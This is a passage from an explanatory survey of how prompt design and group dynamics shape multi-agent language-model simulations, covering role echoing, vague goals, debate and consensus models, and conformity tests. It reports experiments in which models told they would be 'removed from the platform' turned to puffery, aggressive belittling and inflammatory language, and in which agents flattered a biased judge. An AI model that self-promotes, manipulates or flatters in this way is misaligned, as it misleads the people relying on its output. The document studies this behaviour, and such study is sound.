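The relation between the roles seems to matter too. In conversations between a doctor and a patient, most models did not echo at all. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority kept the models in their roles. But Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30% of the medical conversations, compared with 11.5% of the commercial ones. A relation such as manager and subordinate also adds social pressure to the prompt, even if the builder doesn't intend it.

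The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in two fields, one naming its role and one holding its message, and have the harness pass on only the message. Echoing then fell to about 9%. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this on GPT and Claude Sonnet models but not on the Gemini models, where echoing was worst, so it is unknown whether the fix would work there. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

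### Private information

Agents in a negotiation usually have information that the other side lacks, such as a budget. The harness can keep one agent's prompt out of another's, but it can't stop an agent from mentioning that information. The builder has to rely on an instruction to prevent this, and if the instruction is vague, the agent has to decide what is secret.

The prompt for the hotel customer instructed the agent to reveal "only the necessary information" and not to reveal its preferences or budget, but also listed a king-size bed as a requirement. The agent couldn't book a king-size bed without asking for one, so it had to break one instruction to follow the other. Listing each item the agent may disclose avoids this conflict.

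One customer agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, told the hotel that $170 was "pushing my budget", then accepted its offer of the room with breakfast for $175. Shekkizhar and colleagues present this as a success because the agent sounded like a customer throughout. But the standard hotel prompt set a budget of $150, subtracted a point for every dollar above it, and awarded 5 points for Wi-Fi and 3 for breakfast. Under that prompt, the booking scored −25 + 5 + 3 = −17. Accepting may still have been the right choice, since the prompt gave no score for leaving without a room.

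So an agent can keep its role and still do badly by its stated payoff. Every customer agent in the commercial settings had a numerical payoff, but many lost their roles anyway, so specifying an agent's aim is a separate task from keeping it in its role.

### The aim

A goal can specify the prize without specifying how to win it. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the prompt told each agent that the discussion was "a zero-sum game" with one winner, that it could win only if "the Evaluator" adopted its proposal, and that its first priority was to complete the task. The loser would "receive no benefits" and "be removed from the platform". The prompt didn't state what the evaluator would look for.

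Ma and colleagues describe each agent's reward as

*R* = λ₁ · task + λ₂ · competition

where λ₂ is zero in an ordinary debate. The agents never received values for the two weights, so theirs was a case of several aims without weights. "First priority" suggests that the task should count for more, but the penalty applied only to losing.

The main group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They searched for answers to difficult factual questions, wrote research proposals, and wrote short persuasive essays on social issues. A language model scored their contributions from 0 to 4 for several behaviours. Puffery means making grand, uncheckable claims about one's own work. An incendiary tone means trying to provoke fear, anger or urgency, and aggressiveness means belittling the other agents or their ideas. Each cell in the table gives the results for an ordinary debate, a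 debate with the threat, and a debate with the threat and a fair judge, in that order.

| Task | Puffery | Incendiary tone | Aggressiveness | Accuracy or factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.11 → 0.44 → 0.19 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0.08 → 0.31 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Research proposals | 0.74 → 2.62 → 1.76 | 0 → 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.06 → 1.59 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.10 → 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 → 1.80 → 1.14 | 0.24 → 1.62 → 0.93 | 0.14 → 1.17 → 0.62 | 0.50 → 0.26 → 0.36 |

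Puffery and aggressiveness rose on every task, but far more on the two that had no right answer. The incendiary tone appeared mostly in the essays, where one agent called a ban on selling cultured meat "a Crime Against Our Future". Such language is common in persuasive writing, so the threat probably amplified a tendency that the task already encouraged. Under the threat, essays also drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%. Research proposals drifted less often, at 17.5%, down from 25.4%, so competition doesn't always make agents drift off topic. A group of ten models behaved much like the group of four.

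The fair judge was another agent that scored every proposal after each round and gave advice. For essays and research proposals, its criteria were comprehensiveness, detail, feasibility and novelty. All three competitive behaviours fell on both tasks and factuality partly recovered, even though the threat was still in the prompt. One explanation is that the judge showed agents what counted as a good proposal, which their goal had left unspecified, so boasting was no longer their best guess at how to win. A biased judge, which praised one agent whatever it wrote, increased flattery.

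On the factual questions, the judge halved accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that it made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. The scoring criteria may also have lowered accuracy. The judge scored clarity and confidence as well as likely accuracy, and its prompt didn't contain the correct answer, so an agent could improve its score by stating a wrong answer more clearly.

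The experiment can't isolate the effect of the threatened removal, because the same prompt also introduced the single winner and the unseen evaluator. A builder who wants competition could test each of these instructions separately. No judge read the exchange in the basic Hunger Game debate, unlike in Irving and colleagues' version, so inflated claims carried no penalty.

### A loose task with a simple score

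*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave agents a more peaceful task with an equally underspecified goal. It is named after Nomic, a game whose players change the rules. Agents read a legal dilemma, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tie or undecided vote earned 5 points each. Agents had no ideology or standard for a good law, but they could see all earlier votes and scores.

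Hota and Jokinen ran ten open models, both in groups of five copies of one model and in mixed groups of ten. Agents returned a vote they had received in the next round 45% of the time in same-model groups and 16% in mixed ones. Between consecutive rounds, agents in mixed groups moved into or out of the winning bloc 39% of the time. Hota and Jokinen describe these patterns as alliances, reciprocity and betrayal that nobody had prescribed.

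Some of the difference comes from group size. An agent voting at random would pick a given member of a group of five 20% of the time, and a given member of a group of ten 10% of the time. Both observed rates are above those baselines, but the gap between the groups is smaller than it looks. Copies of one model may also rate the same proposals highly, so two of them could vote for each other without trading votes. Group size also explains the denser network of votes that Hota and Jokinen found in same-model groups (0.25 against 0.11) and took as a sign of closer mutual support. When each agent in a group of *n* casts one vote, the density is always 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten.

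The scoring rule also gives the group more points for deadlock than for making laws, which was the agents' task. If all five agents vote for themselves, each earns 5 points and the group earns 25. If they pass a law, the group earns 10.

Agents in mixed groups didn't follow that incentive. They voted for themselves between 3% and 44% of the time, although a vote for someone else could only help a rival in that round. Reciprocity can't explain much of this, since these agents seldom returned votes. They may have been voting for the proposals they judged best, which would fit the uneven results: DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. If so, the prompt's only explicit payoff influenced them less than an unstated idea of what a good law is. Same-model groups behaved differently, and copies of Llama 2 voted for themselves 87% of the time.

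To claim that agents trade votes, a builder would need further runs in which the agents can't see who voted for whom. If agents return votes at the same rate in those runs, they weren't trading votes in the original ones.

### When to stop

People end a conversation when they have what they wanted or run out of time. An agent with no stated aim can't tell when it is finished, and it is under no time pressure. Li and colleagues saw agents in *CAMEL* thank each other or say goodbye over and over. Sometimes the agents seemed to recognise that they were in a loop but continued anyway.

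The prompt told the instructing agent to reply with a single marker word once the task was done. The harness ended the conversation when that word appeared, after 40 messages, or after three rounds without an instruction. A simulation needs these limits as well as the marker word because the marker depends on the agent's judgement. A message limit alone would cut some conversations off before they finished and let others fill up with pleasantries.

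A stopping rule can also become a goal for the debaters. If the prompt says that the exchange ends once their answers match, they have a reason to agree that is unrelated to the question. In a debate meant to study agreement, the harness should apply that rule without telling the debaters, or run a fixed number of rounds.

### How many failures come from the specification

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count of failures in teams of agents. Expert annotators read complete records of runs, labelled each problem and refined the labels until they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. The researchers then used a language model to apply it to more than 1,600 records from seven systems, most of which did programming,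 mathematics or similar work.

System design, the category closest to poor specification, accounts for 44.2% of the failures. These include repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%) and disobeying the role specification (1.5%).

The 44.2% figure is not the share of failures that better prompts would prevent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the category as "specification ambiguity, role unclarity, missing constraints", but the labels within it describe what agents did, not what their prompts lacked. An agent can disobey a clear instruction, and lost history is often caused by the harness. On the other hand, MAST puts failure to ask for clarification, another 6.8%, in a different category, though a vague prompt often makes a question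 necessary.

Cemri and colleagues directly tested the effect of better role specifications in ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Rewriting the prompts raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same underlying model, which is a useful gain, but most of the failures remained.

MAST's way of assigning causes has also drawn criticism. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* objects that a designer can't use MAST to predict which of the 14 failures a planned system will have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several causes for one failure because causes often interact, which makes any single percentage harder to interpret. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, models that judged the same outputs under the same definitions disagreed about the detailed cause. MAST's percentages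 also depend on a model's labels, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

The 1.5% figure for disobeying a role and the echoing rates of up to 70% measure different things. Cemri and colleagues counted role disobedience as a share of all failures in teams with a common goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues counted echoing as a share of conversations between agents with competing interests, and included only conversations that ended in a completed deal. A system that records every booking as a success would not detect that the agent playing the customer had started talking like the hotel. *MAESTRO* found that 75.17% of failures produced no error signal, only a plausible but useless answer, so a builder has to read the transcripts.

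### Rewriting a vague prompt

The purchasing agent's instruction can now serve as an example. The vague version might be:

> You are the purchasing manager of a bakery. A flour mill has written to you. Get a good deal, and be helpful to the supplier.

It gives a title and two aims without weights. It has no limits, nothing about what to keep private and no point at which to stop. A tighter version could read:

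> You buy flour for a bakery and speak only for the bakery. The other agent sells for a mill, and only that agent sets the mill's prices. Score each offer as 0.7 × savings + 0.3 × goodwill. Savings earns 1 point for each per cent below last year's price, and goodwill earns 1 point for each month of the contract, up to 10. Never pay more than last year's price or accept delivery after 1 March. Leaving without a deal scores 6, because another mill has made an offer worth that much. You may tell the mill how much flour you need and when, but do not reveal the weights or the other mill's offer. You may send six messages. By the sixth, sign the highest-scoring open offer if it scores above 6; otherwise, leave. Then end the conversation.

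Offer A from the earlier example scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, so the agent should sign it if nothing better appears. Offer B scores 5.6, and the agent should leave rather than accept it. The harness should calculate the scores itself, enforce the six-message limit and require a role field in every reply.

The new prompt may still be wrong, because it treats a long contract as a measure of goodwill, and a mill that expects prices to rise might prefer a short one. But the assumption is now written down, so the company can see it and object.

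The tighter version can't show how much weight the agent would have chosen to give goodwill, whether it would have refused a poor offer without permission to leave, or how long it would have kept talking. If the instructions are tightened far enough, the prompt will determine the result. When most runs end in contracts much like offer A, the formula is enough to explain them, and they provide no evidence about the model's inclinations.

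A builder who wants to study those inclinations can relax one part of the instructions at a time. For example, they could delete only the scoring formula and the two scores of 6, and keep the roles, the limits on price and delivery, the disclosure rules and the six-message cap. The contracts would then reflect the agents' own idea of a good deal, with less risk of distortion from swapped roles or an endless exchange of thanks.

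## Predicting where a group of agents will settle

Suppose several purchasing agents receive the relaxed prompt, without the scoring formula, and must agree on offer A or offer B. When asked alone, each agent picks A about two times in three, although nothing in the prompt makes either offer better. Before paying for hundreds of runs, the builder wants to know whether discussion will leave the group divided or lead it to agree on A.

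Where a group of agents settles depends on the number of agents, who sees whose answers, and whether the agents run on the same model. It also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it chooses unlikely words more often. Researchers have built mathematical models of debate from these settings, but their basic predictions differ. In one, discussion leaves the average opinion unchanged, while in another, a lean of a few percentage points grows until almost all the agents agree.

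### Why discussion may change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, represent an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 2 for A and 1 for B chooses A with probability 2/3. In every round, the agent adds 1 to the matching count for each of its neighbours' latest answers and for its own, then answers again from the new counts.

Suppose three agents with these counts all see one another. Each chooses A with probability 2/3, so the expected number of A's among the three answers is 2. An agent's expected belief in A after the round is

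(2 + 2) / (3 + 3) = 4/6 = 2/3

which is where it started. The actual number of A's varies. With probability 8/27, all three agents choose A and belief rises to 5/6. With probability 7/27, at most one does, and belief falls to 1/2 or 1/3. Over many runs, these moves cancel out.

The result holds for any counts. If an agent's count for A is *a* out of a total of *s*, its belief is *p* = *a*/*s*. It sees *n* answers, each of which is A with probability *p* on average, so

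expected new belief = (*a* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = (*sp* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The value still changes within a single run, mostly in the early rounds, because three new answers double a total of 3 but add only a tenth to a total of 30. Each run then settles at its own level.

The proof assumes that the agents choose from a fixed list of answers and that every answer adds the same amount to the counts of the agents who see it, however well it was argued. It also assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees, including itself. Identical agents who all see one another meet this condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. Three agents in a line, each seeing only itself and its neighbours, may not meet it. Suppose each starts with counts of 1 and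 1, and only the agent at one end answers A. Starting from that end, their beliefs in A become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief is 0.40 but the average of the three is about 0.38, so its expected belief falls slightly in the next round.

Choi and colleagues state their theorem for belief in the correct answer, but the proof doesn't depend on that answer being correct, so it applies equally to belief in offer A. Discussion among the purchasing agents would then add neither a reason to prefer A nor extra bias towards it, and the average over many runs would reflect only their initial preference. A single debate would tell us much less about that preference, because the agents could settle well above or below 2/3.

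By contrast, if five agents vote before talking, A wins a majority 79% of the time, and with 25 agents this rises to about 96%. Choi and colleagues prove that a vote in a large enough group almost always picks the answer an individual agent is most likely to give. This helps when that answer is correct, but in the purchasing example it magnifies a preference that nobody chose.

They tested the theory with groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. Voting without debate averaged 76.9% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, while the best form of debate reached 73.8% and 69.9%. The average accuracy of individual agents mostly stayed level from round to round, as the theorem predicts. One exception was formal logic, where Qwen's agents became less accurate in every round, falling from 49.4% to 40.5%.

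Unchanged accuracy is also a weak test of the theorem, because the theorem concerns belief on a single question and the researchers averaged over many. If debate moved agents towards the right answer on questions where they already favoured it, and away from it on the others, average accuracy could stay the same while opinion shifted on every question.

Later work looks for ways to break the neutrality. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that more varied first answers raise the starting chance of success but don't change how the debate then proceeds. Weighting answers by confidence does raise expected belief in the correct answer, as long as confidence correlates with correctness. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training gives each agent a private critique of the discussion that favours the right answer. Neither method has an obvious equivalent when no answer is right,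 and weighting by confidence would then favour whichever option the models were most confident in.

The theory is also limited to a fixed list of answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that it could cover free text by grouping similar responses. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) objects that open-ended writing has no finite set of options to count, and that a judge's continuous quality score need not stay constant. The theorem could therefore apply when agents choose between two offers, but not when they debate and draft a contract.

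### How a slight lean can become near-unanimity

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, starts from a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Each agent chooses between two options, which count as +1 and −1. For a large group of identical agents, the average choice follows

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[β(*J* · *m*(*t*) + *h*)]

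Here *m*(*t*) is the average choice in round *t*. It is 1 if everyone chose +1, 0 for an even split and −1 if everyone chose −1. *J* is the strength of the pull towards the others' answers, and *h* is the agents' own lean, which is positive if they favour +1. β is the inverse of the noise, so when β is high, agents nearly always follow the stronger pull. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

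With *J* = 1, a slight lean of *h* = 0.05 and an even split at the start, the average settles near 0.05 when β = 0.5, so about 52.5% of agents choose the favoured option. When β = 2, the average rises to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95 over the first five rounds and settles near 0.97, so more than 98% of agents choose that option. Close to an even split, tanh(*x*) is almost equal to *x*, so each round multiplies a small imbalance by about β*J*. The imbalance grows if β*J* is above the threshold of 1 and dies away if it is below.

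A group above the threshold can also settle on the option its agents individually choose less often. With β = 2, there is a second resting point near −0.95, and the formula leads there from any start below about −0.10, where fewer than 45% of agents choose the favoured option. Alone, each of these agents would choose it about 55% of the time. In a group of ten, there is a 26% chance that four or fewer do so in the first round. In a group of 100, the chance of starting below 45% is about 2%. Small groups are therefore harder to predict from their agents' individual preferences, and chance continues to affect them in later rounds. Okawa adds a noise term for this, which turns the sharp threshold into a gradual change.

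To apply the formula to a debate, Okawa replaces β with 1/*T*, where *T* is the sampling temperature, and *J* with λρ(*N* − 1). Here λ is how strongly the model conforms, *N* is the number of agents, and ρ is the fraction of the other agents that each agent sees. The threshold then lies at about λρ*N*/*T* = 1. A builder can stay below the threshold by raising the temperature, showing each agent fewer answers, or using fewer agents.

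### Counting and conforming

Choi's and Okawa's agents both respond to what other agents chose, but not equally strongly. The table shows how often, on average, agents would choose A in the next round after a given share chose it in this one. It assumes that Okawa's agents have no preference of their own and that the share matches the current belief of Choi's agents.

| Chose A this round | Counting | Conforming, β*J* = 0.5 | Conforming, β*J* = 2 |
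|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 69% |
| 75% | 75% | 62% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% | 96% |

In the counting model, each answer adds 1 to a total, while in Okawa's it multiplies the odds of choosing +1 over −1. Those odds are *e* raised to the power 2β(*Jm* + *h*), so the effects of several answers compound quickly. A counting agent also becomes harder to influence over time because it keeps its whole history, while an agent in Okawa's formula responds only to the latest round.

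Estornell and Liu reach a similar kind of multiplication by another route. In their theory, a model reads a prompt, infers an underlying idea, which they call a latent concept, and writes its response from that idea. The weight of a concept θ in the next round is proportional to

P(*x* | θ) · P(θ) · P(*z*₁ | θ) · P(*z*₂ | θ) · … · P(*z*ₙ | θ)

where *x* is the question and the *z*'s are the responses from the previous round. Suppose two concepts start out equally plausible, and every response is twice as likely under the first as under the second. After ten responses, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that the leading concept changes between rounds goes to zero. Enough similar responses eventually drown out the question itself. When more agents share the same misconception, the expected accuracy of the debate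 falls.

The formula treats each response as separate evidence. Ten copies of one model provide much less evidence than ten independent sources, because they share their training and their mistakes, so an agent that applies the formula to their responses becomes far too certain. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the latent-concept and counting accounts as complementary and "seemingly opposing". The two accounts make different assumptions about how a model uses its peers' responses, and an experiment on a given model can test which account is closer to its behavior.

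### Portfolios and judges

Okawa ran experiments on group choice with eleven models. In the simplest, agents chose between two meaningless symbols, and in another they assigned a task to either Jane or John. Okawa could bias the agents toward one option by making its token more probable. Even weak biases led to nearly unanimous groups at low temperatures, but not at high ones. Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers also weakened the consensus.

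An agent with a slight preference follows it more consistently at a low temperature even if it sees nobody else's answer, so near-unanimity at low temperature is not enough to show conformity. With *J* = 0 and *h* = 0.2, the formula gives an average choice of 0.20 at *T* = 1 and 0.96 at *T* = 0.1. Better evidence for conformity is that the bias grew after the first round, once agents had seen one another's answers. In the Jane and John task, Okawa's fitted conformity was positive for DeepSeek and the Llama models but negative for the GPT variants, which would mean that the GPT agents tended to move away from the group.

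The investment experiment is closer to the purchasing agents' situation. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano acted as financial advisers for someone with $10,000 who wanted a "diversified portfolio" of "the best assets". The prompt gave no time horizon or risk limit. Over seven rounds, each agent read the other proposals and revised its own. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money in American assets and varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, with 50 runs at each setting. At temperatures below about 0.5, the agents agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios concentrated in the United States, which earned lower returns than the portfolios from higher temperatures. Concentration in technology companies followed the same pattern.

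The returns cover only five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, so the same concentration could have done well in another period. American companies make up more than half of the world's stock market by value, so a high American share is not in itself a mistake. The share's growth during the discussion is more informative, because the client had given no new reason for it.

In the judging experiment, groups of six GPT-3.5 copies or six GPT-4 copies compared 148 pairs of answers, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. At low temperatures, the groups converged on preferring their own model's answers and agreed less often with human judges. The GPT-3.5 result is clearer, since GPT-4 may have preferred its own answers because they were better.

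### Mixed groups as a remedy

Okawa's formula also suggests why mixed groups might resist a biased consensus. If the agents differ, the group's next average is the mean of several S-shaped curves, which is flatter than any one of them. Opposing leans help most. With β = 2 and *J* = 1, a group split equally between agents with leans of 0.5 and −0.5 stays evenly divided, although β*J* is twice the threshold. If all the agents lean the same way, a mixed group can still agree on the shared preference.

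The direct test used three agents at temperature 1.2. As Okawa varied the artificial lean, groups of three identical agents ended with averages from −0.7 to 0.5, while a group with one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. In the investment and judging tasks, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models. Agents at a mix of temperatures (1.4 to 1.6 for investment, 1.3 to 1.7 for judging) showed less bias and performed better than agents at a single temperature. These temperatures are well above the range where bias was strongest. Okawa did not test whether a mixture of models would have diversified the portfolios.

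Mixing models can also lower accuracy. Estornell and Liu ran ordinary debates among six agents, using either one model for all six or two models for three agents each. In all twelve mixed cases, the group was less accurate than six copies of the better model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 63%, six copies of Llama 3 scored 55%, and the mixed group scored 56%. But a builder who has no right answers to check against can't tell which model is better, and may reasonably care more about keeping one model's preferences from deciding the result.

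Giving copies of one model different roles is a weaker substitute. When Choi and colleagues assigned copies of Qwen roles such as mathematician, lawyer and economist, voting still scored higher than debate on school mathematics, 93.7% to 89.0%. On medical questions, debate scored slightly higher, 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

### A payoff for matching

Unlike the setups described so far, the naming game that Anagnou and Salge use as an example rewards agents for agreeing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) placed 24 copies of one model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each chose a name from a list of ten letters, with the same payoffs of +100 and −50 as before. Each agent saw its last five interactions and its score from them, but the prompt didn't mention a wider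 group.

If a partner picks a given name with probability *p*, choosing that name earns 150*p* − 50 points on average, so the best choice is the name the partner is most likely to pick. This gives agents a good reason to follow others, which the investment advisers lacked. The payoffs don't determine which name the group should adopt, because all ten are worth the same.

Groups of agents agreed on a common name with all four models, and with three of them did so within 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. They settled on some names much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues limited the choice of names to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split over 10,000 trials. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups usually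 settled on M.

The difference came from how the model handled failure. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M with probability 0.848. If the letters in that history were swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q with the same probability, but this agent chose Q with probability 0.451.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that interaction can create a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, but the agents were unbiased only when they had no history. Given particular histories, a single copy already preferred M, which a test of one agent with those histories can reveal. Builders can therefore predict some surprising group outcomes without running the group.

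The favoured name was also harder to dislodge. After a group had settled, the researchers added committed agents, which always used the other name. For Llama 3, a committed share of 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, could overturn the weaker convention. The highest share needed was 67%, for Llama 2. In Llama 3.1 groups, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents.

### Larger groups and certain outcomes

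In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used single-agent tests to predict how groups of any size would behave. With two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each history. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups without calling the model again, and the results closely matched live runs.

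The experiments covered eleven pairs of words and four models. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. A Llama agent alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Individual agents were nearly neutral between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

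Chance mattered less as groups grew. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group they average out and the model's systematic bias determines the result. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100% as size increased. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama groups never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

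Identical results from a hundred runs of a large simulation can look more meaningful than they are. In the naming game, both words earned the same points, so a word could win every time without being better than the other. Flint and colleagues studied only groups of identical agents with a payoff for matching, and group size could have a different effect in a debate without that payoff.

### Does it matter who sees whom?

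Engineers and sociologists had a theory of consensus long before language models. In its classical form, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. Opinions never leave the range they started in. If the weights are balanced, so that every agent has equal total influence, the group's average never changes and every agent's opinion converges to it. The network determines how fast this happens. A standard measure of the speed is algebraic connectivity, which is higher when a network is harder to split into separate parts.

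*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested these assumptions on eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts gave an agent a prior belief in a claim, such as 35%, and then a peer's belief. Dhayalkar measured the agent's new belief from its next-token probabilities. In 22% to 68% of exchanges, depending on the model, the new belief fell outside the range between the two earlier beliefs. Agents moved away from their peer's belief in 5% to 24% of exchanges where the two clearly disagreed. The average belief of a pair also changed, which counts against both Choi's theorem and DeGroot's model, since both predict a constant average.

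Dhayalkar then ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on four networks: a complete network, a ring, a star and a "small world" of mostly local links. Changing the network moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents that followed a rule fitted to the earlier measurements, connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. Four of the eight models tended to end up believing falsehoods, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. On identical networks, switching between neutral, assertive, hedged and verbose messages also shifted Qwen2.5-3B's final average belief by a mean of 0.43.

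The paper's title overstates the evidence. In the balanced classical model, the final average equals the starting average on any connected network, so finding that connectivity doesn't predict the final average is consistent with the theory. For the two smallest language models, however, groups that began with an average belief of 0.3 ended in the same place as groups that began at 0.7, which does contradict the theory. Part of that movement may come from the set-up, because the agents' starting beliefs were scripted and a language model may return to the view it learned in training.

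The result is also compatible with Okawa's finding that sparser groups agree less. In the large simulations, every agent heard from one random neighbour per round, whatever the network's shape. A denser network changed which neighbours an agent might hear from, but not how many it heard at once, and Okawa's threshold depends on that number. A builder may see little difference between a ring and a star, but could see a large one between showing an agent two answers and showing it twenty.

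Committed minorities had less influence here than in the naming game. When 10% of the agents held firmly to the truth, they moved the final average by at most 0.15 and mainly prevented agreement. Dhayalkar contrasts this with models of human opinion, in which a committed minority typically wins others over. The payoff may explain the difference from the naming game, where an agent loses points whenever it fails to match a committed partner.

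Before running the purchasing agents as a group, the builder can measure how one of them responds. The builder gives that agent scripted rounds in which anywhere from zero to ten of its ten colleagues chose offer A, swapping the order of the offers in half the trials, and then plots how often the agent chooses A against the share of colleagues who did. If the agent responds only to the latest round, a large group will stop moving where this curve crosses the diagonal. Groups near a crossing move towards it if the curve is flatter than the diagonal there, and away from it if the curve is steeper. A curve that lies along the diagonal would fit the constant-belief theorem. The naming game is a reason to repeat the test with several different histories, because an agent that looks neutral in its first round may not be neutral in its third.

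## Telling persuasion from conformity when a debate converges

The scripted test shows how often a purchasing agent chooses offer A as more of its colleagues choose it, but not why. Their arguments may have convinced the agent, it may have copied their choice, or it may have changed its answer only because the harness prompted it twice. A group can also agree without its members influencing each other if they share a bias from training. Researchers can't use accuracy to separate these explanations when no answer is correct, so they have to compare the debate with versions that leave out, for example, the other agents or their reasons.

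### Ten changes of answer

Suppose ten agents each choose offer B when answering alone, then join separate debates with colleagues who favour A, and all ten switch. The builder reruns the round that followed each agent's first answer, keeping the same request to reconsider but removing the colleagues' messages. If four of the ten still switch, the best estimate is that the colleagues account for six of the ten changes.

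Ten reruns give only a rough estimate. Four switches in ten is compatible with a true rate of switching without peers of 12% to 74%, so the peers could account for between three and nine changes.

The builder also has to rerun the agents that did not switch, because rerunning only those that did can overstate the peers' influence. Suppose 25 agents joined such debates and ten switched. When the builder reruns all 25 without peers, four of those ten switch, and so do six of the other fifteen. That makes ten switches with peers and ten without, so the peers added none, though rerunning only the first ten would have suggested they added six. Agents that switch 40% of the time, whatever they read, would produce these numbers.

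Even in the first case, the six changes show influence, which could be persuasion or copying. A third version of the round, in which each agent sees its colleagues' choices but not their reasons, can help tell the two apart. If four of the six agents still switch, the choices alone were enough for them, and the reasons may have made the difference for the other two.

### The same test on 5,200 answers

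Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this comparison with groups of five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept 1,040 questions on which the agents' first answers differed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: without peers, with its peers' choices, and with their choices and reasoning.

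| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held firm without peers, but took a peer's answer after seeing only choices | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held firm in both of those conditions, but took a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

Hao and colleagues use "strict conformity" for the 960 cases, which make up 29.3% of the pairs that did not change without peers. The label is too strong, because when a question has a right answer, a peer's choice is evidence and adopting it can be sensible. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

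The figure of 960 also depends on the counting method. Agents that saw only choices changed their answers 2,436 times, and in 1,342 of those cases the agent also changed without peers. But another 581 pairs changed only without peers, so showing the choices raised the total by just 513. In that net figure, changes that the peers prevented cancel out changes that they caused, but the figure of 960 includes some unstable agents that happened to keep their answers in their single rerun.

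Even at a temperature of zero, three identical first-round calls to GPT-4o disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons on a set of science questions. Agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, so the rerun without peers needs the same wording as the debate.

The no-peer baseline also needs to come from the same model. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw its peers' choices, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to switch answers. Subtracting the no-peer rate from the rate with peers would make the peers' influence negative.

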